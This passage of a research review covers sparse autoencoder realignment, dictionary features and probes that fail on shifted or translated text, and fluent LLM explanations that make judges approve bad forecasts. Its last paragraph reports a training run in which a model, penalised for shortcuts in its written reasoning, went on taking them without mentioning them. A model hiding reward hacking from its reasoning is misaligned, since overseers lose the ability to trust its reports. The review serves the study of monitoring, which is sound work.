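| GPT-2 Small, Edgar | 1.025 | 1.542 | 1.618 |
| GPT-2 Small, HaluEval | 0.737 | 0.921 | 0.963 |
| Pythia-1.4B, FineWeb | 1.091 | 1.315 | 1.354 |
| Pythia-1.4B, Edgar | 0.828 | 1.297 | 1.652 |
| Pythia-1.4B, HaluEval | 1.021 | 1.530 | 1.693 |

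The method from Koriagin's group was the strongest competitor in five of the six rows. Some of the differences are slight, so the saving in time is a clearer advantage than the gain in fidelity. Results for sparse autoencoders were similar, although full retraining sometimes did slightly better on Pythia. On the larger Llama 3.1 8B, realignment raised the score only from 0.789 to 0.794. A random baseline would be useful here too, because removing features with longer directions lowers the score more, whether or not they are the right features.

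The experiments also cast doubt on the gap as a measure of fidelity. With GPT-2 on HaluEval, rotation alone reduced the gap from 7.63 to zero, but the fidelity score fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Adjustment alone left a gap of 5.88 and raised the score to 0.85. Both steps together left a gap of 1.59 and gave the best score, 0.96. So a dictionary can point in exactly the right overall directions and still misdescribe individual features. The proof covers how much activity the main directions miss, but not the effects of single features.

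In one example, GPT-2 predicted the word "American", and the researchers selected three active features. For each feature, they calculated its average effect on the scores of 20 nationality words and subtracted its average effect on the scores of 10 other words. The sum over the three features, which they call class-specificity, was −0.55 with the original dictionary and +1.39 with the realigned one. GPT-2's prediction and the strengths of the three features were the same both times, but a reader would have concluded from the original dictionary that these features lowered the scores of nationality words relative to the other words, and from the realigned one that they raised them.

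The positive number seems more plausible for a model that predicted "American", but other features could have produced the prediction, and this is only one prompt. The feature names also need checking after realignment, because researchers chose them to fit the old dictionary. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a feature can keep its activation and change its meaning.

### Features that do not activate on new text

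Realignment cannot help if the right feature does not activate in the first place. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found such a case in the language model Gemma 2 9B. The feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature was less active in all of them than in English, and it did not activate at all in French. The label is accurate for English text, but an auditor who used the feature to search French conversations would wrongly conclude that nobody had mentioned a living room.

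This was part of a larger comparison between two kinds of probe. Probes are simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's internal activity. One kind used dictionary features and the other used the activity directly. On eight datasets with covariate shift, such as translated texts or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, the direct probes generally did better. The researchers suspected that the dictionary probes had picked up irrelevant features, and used another language model to identify which ones to remove. On two datasets, removing them raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it.

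Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025 for detecting harmful requests. Probes using about 20 dictionary features worked well on requests like those in training but did distinctly worse on new datasets containing new tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Direct probes were nearly perfect on both. Fine-tuning the dictionary on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

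*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes a weakness of direct probes. If one concept always occurs with another in the training data, a probe for the first can score well by detecting the second, then fail when the first appears in a new combination. In a small simulation, sparse autoencoders also failed to reconstruct the new combination. Sparse coding, which searches for the best set of features for each input instead of applying one fixed formula, recovered the concepts.

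The evidence from image models is more favourable. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that classifiers based on dictionary features were more accurate on unfamiliar images than classifiers based on the model's original activity. Dictionaries therefore don't always generalise badly, but a good result on familiar text is not enough to show that a particular dictionary will work on unfamiliar text.

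A poor fit could at least serve as a warning, as explanation shift can for a fraud model. Suresh and colleagues tested this with spelling mistakes. They trained a small model on children's stories without typos and counted how many dictionary features each story activated. With a typo in every word, the number rose by nearly 30%. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 5% of the words of exam questions lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active features rose as the typos increased.

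The researchers call the extra features spurious, but counting them can't establish that, because a misspelled word may require more features. In Llama, a typo can also split a word into different tokens, which alone could activate more features. That can't explain the increase in the small model, which processed text letter by letter. In these experiments, accuracy and the description of the model got worse together, unlike in the example of a dictionary that misses activity the model can still use.

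### Fluent explanations of bad forecasts

Few people outside research will read a dictionary or a table of SHAP values, so many systems have a language model turn the attributions into a short text. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether such texts help with decisions. They used a type of explanation that had scored well for quality in an earlier study.

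An XGBoost model forecast a French household's weekly electricity use from the previous seven weeks, the time of year and public holidays. For each of 60 test weeks, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations based on the forecast and its SHAP values. The same two language models then made 2,730 judgments on five tasks, some with the explanations and some without.

In the most important task, the judges decided whether a forecast was reliable. In some cases, the researchers had altered the recent consumption figures so that consumption looked low in cold weeks and high in warm weeks, then rerun the forecasting model. The SHAP values were correct for these inputs, and the explanations described them as if nothing were wrong.

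| Forecasts | Flagged as unreliable without a written explanation | Flagged with one |
|---|---|---|
| Normal inputs | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Altered inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The explanations halved the share of bad forecasts that the judges caught. They also reduced the number of false alarms, which were already rare. This suggests that the explanations made the judges more willing to approve any forecast, rather than less able to tell good ones from bad. The difference may not matter for a household, but being more willing to approve is harmful in a system where a missed failure is much worse than a false alarm.

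None of the other four tasks showed a significant gain in accuracy. In one of them, the judges estimated the size of the forecast's error, and the researchers sometimes gave them an explanation written for a different week. Accuracy was 45.0% without an explanation, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with the wrong one. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 respectively. The right explanation raised confidence significantly, and the increase with the wrong one just missed significance (p = 0.051), so it is plausible but not certain that any fluent text would have raised confidence.

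The judges were not people, and both language models were more than a year old by the time of the study. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that fluent text would sway people more easily, but did not test this. They studied only one household and one way of corrupting the data. Their results do show that every step of an explanation can be faithful to the one before it while the forecast is worthless. They suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the explanation.

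A language model can also write an account of its own work, and training can make that account less complete. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The cause was a distorted reward, not biased data. Google used the incident to illustrate why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.
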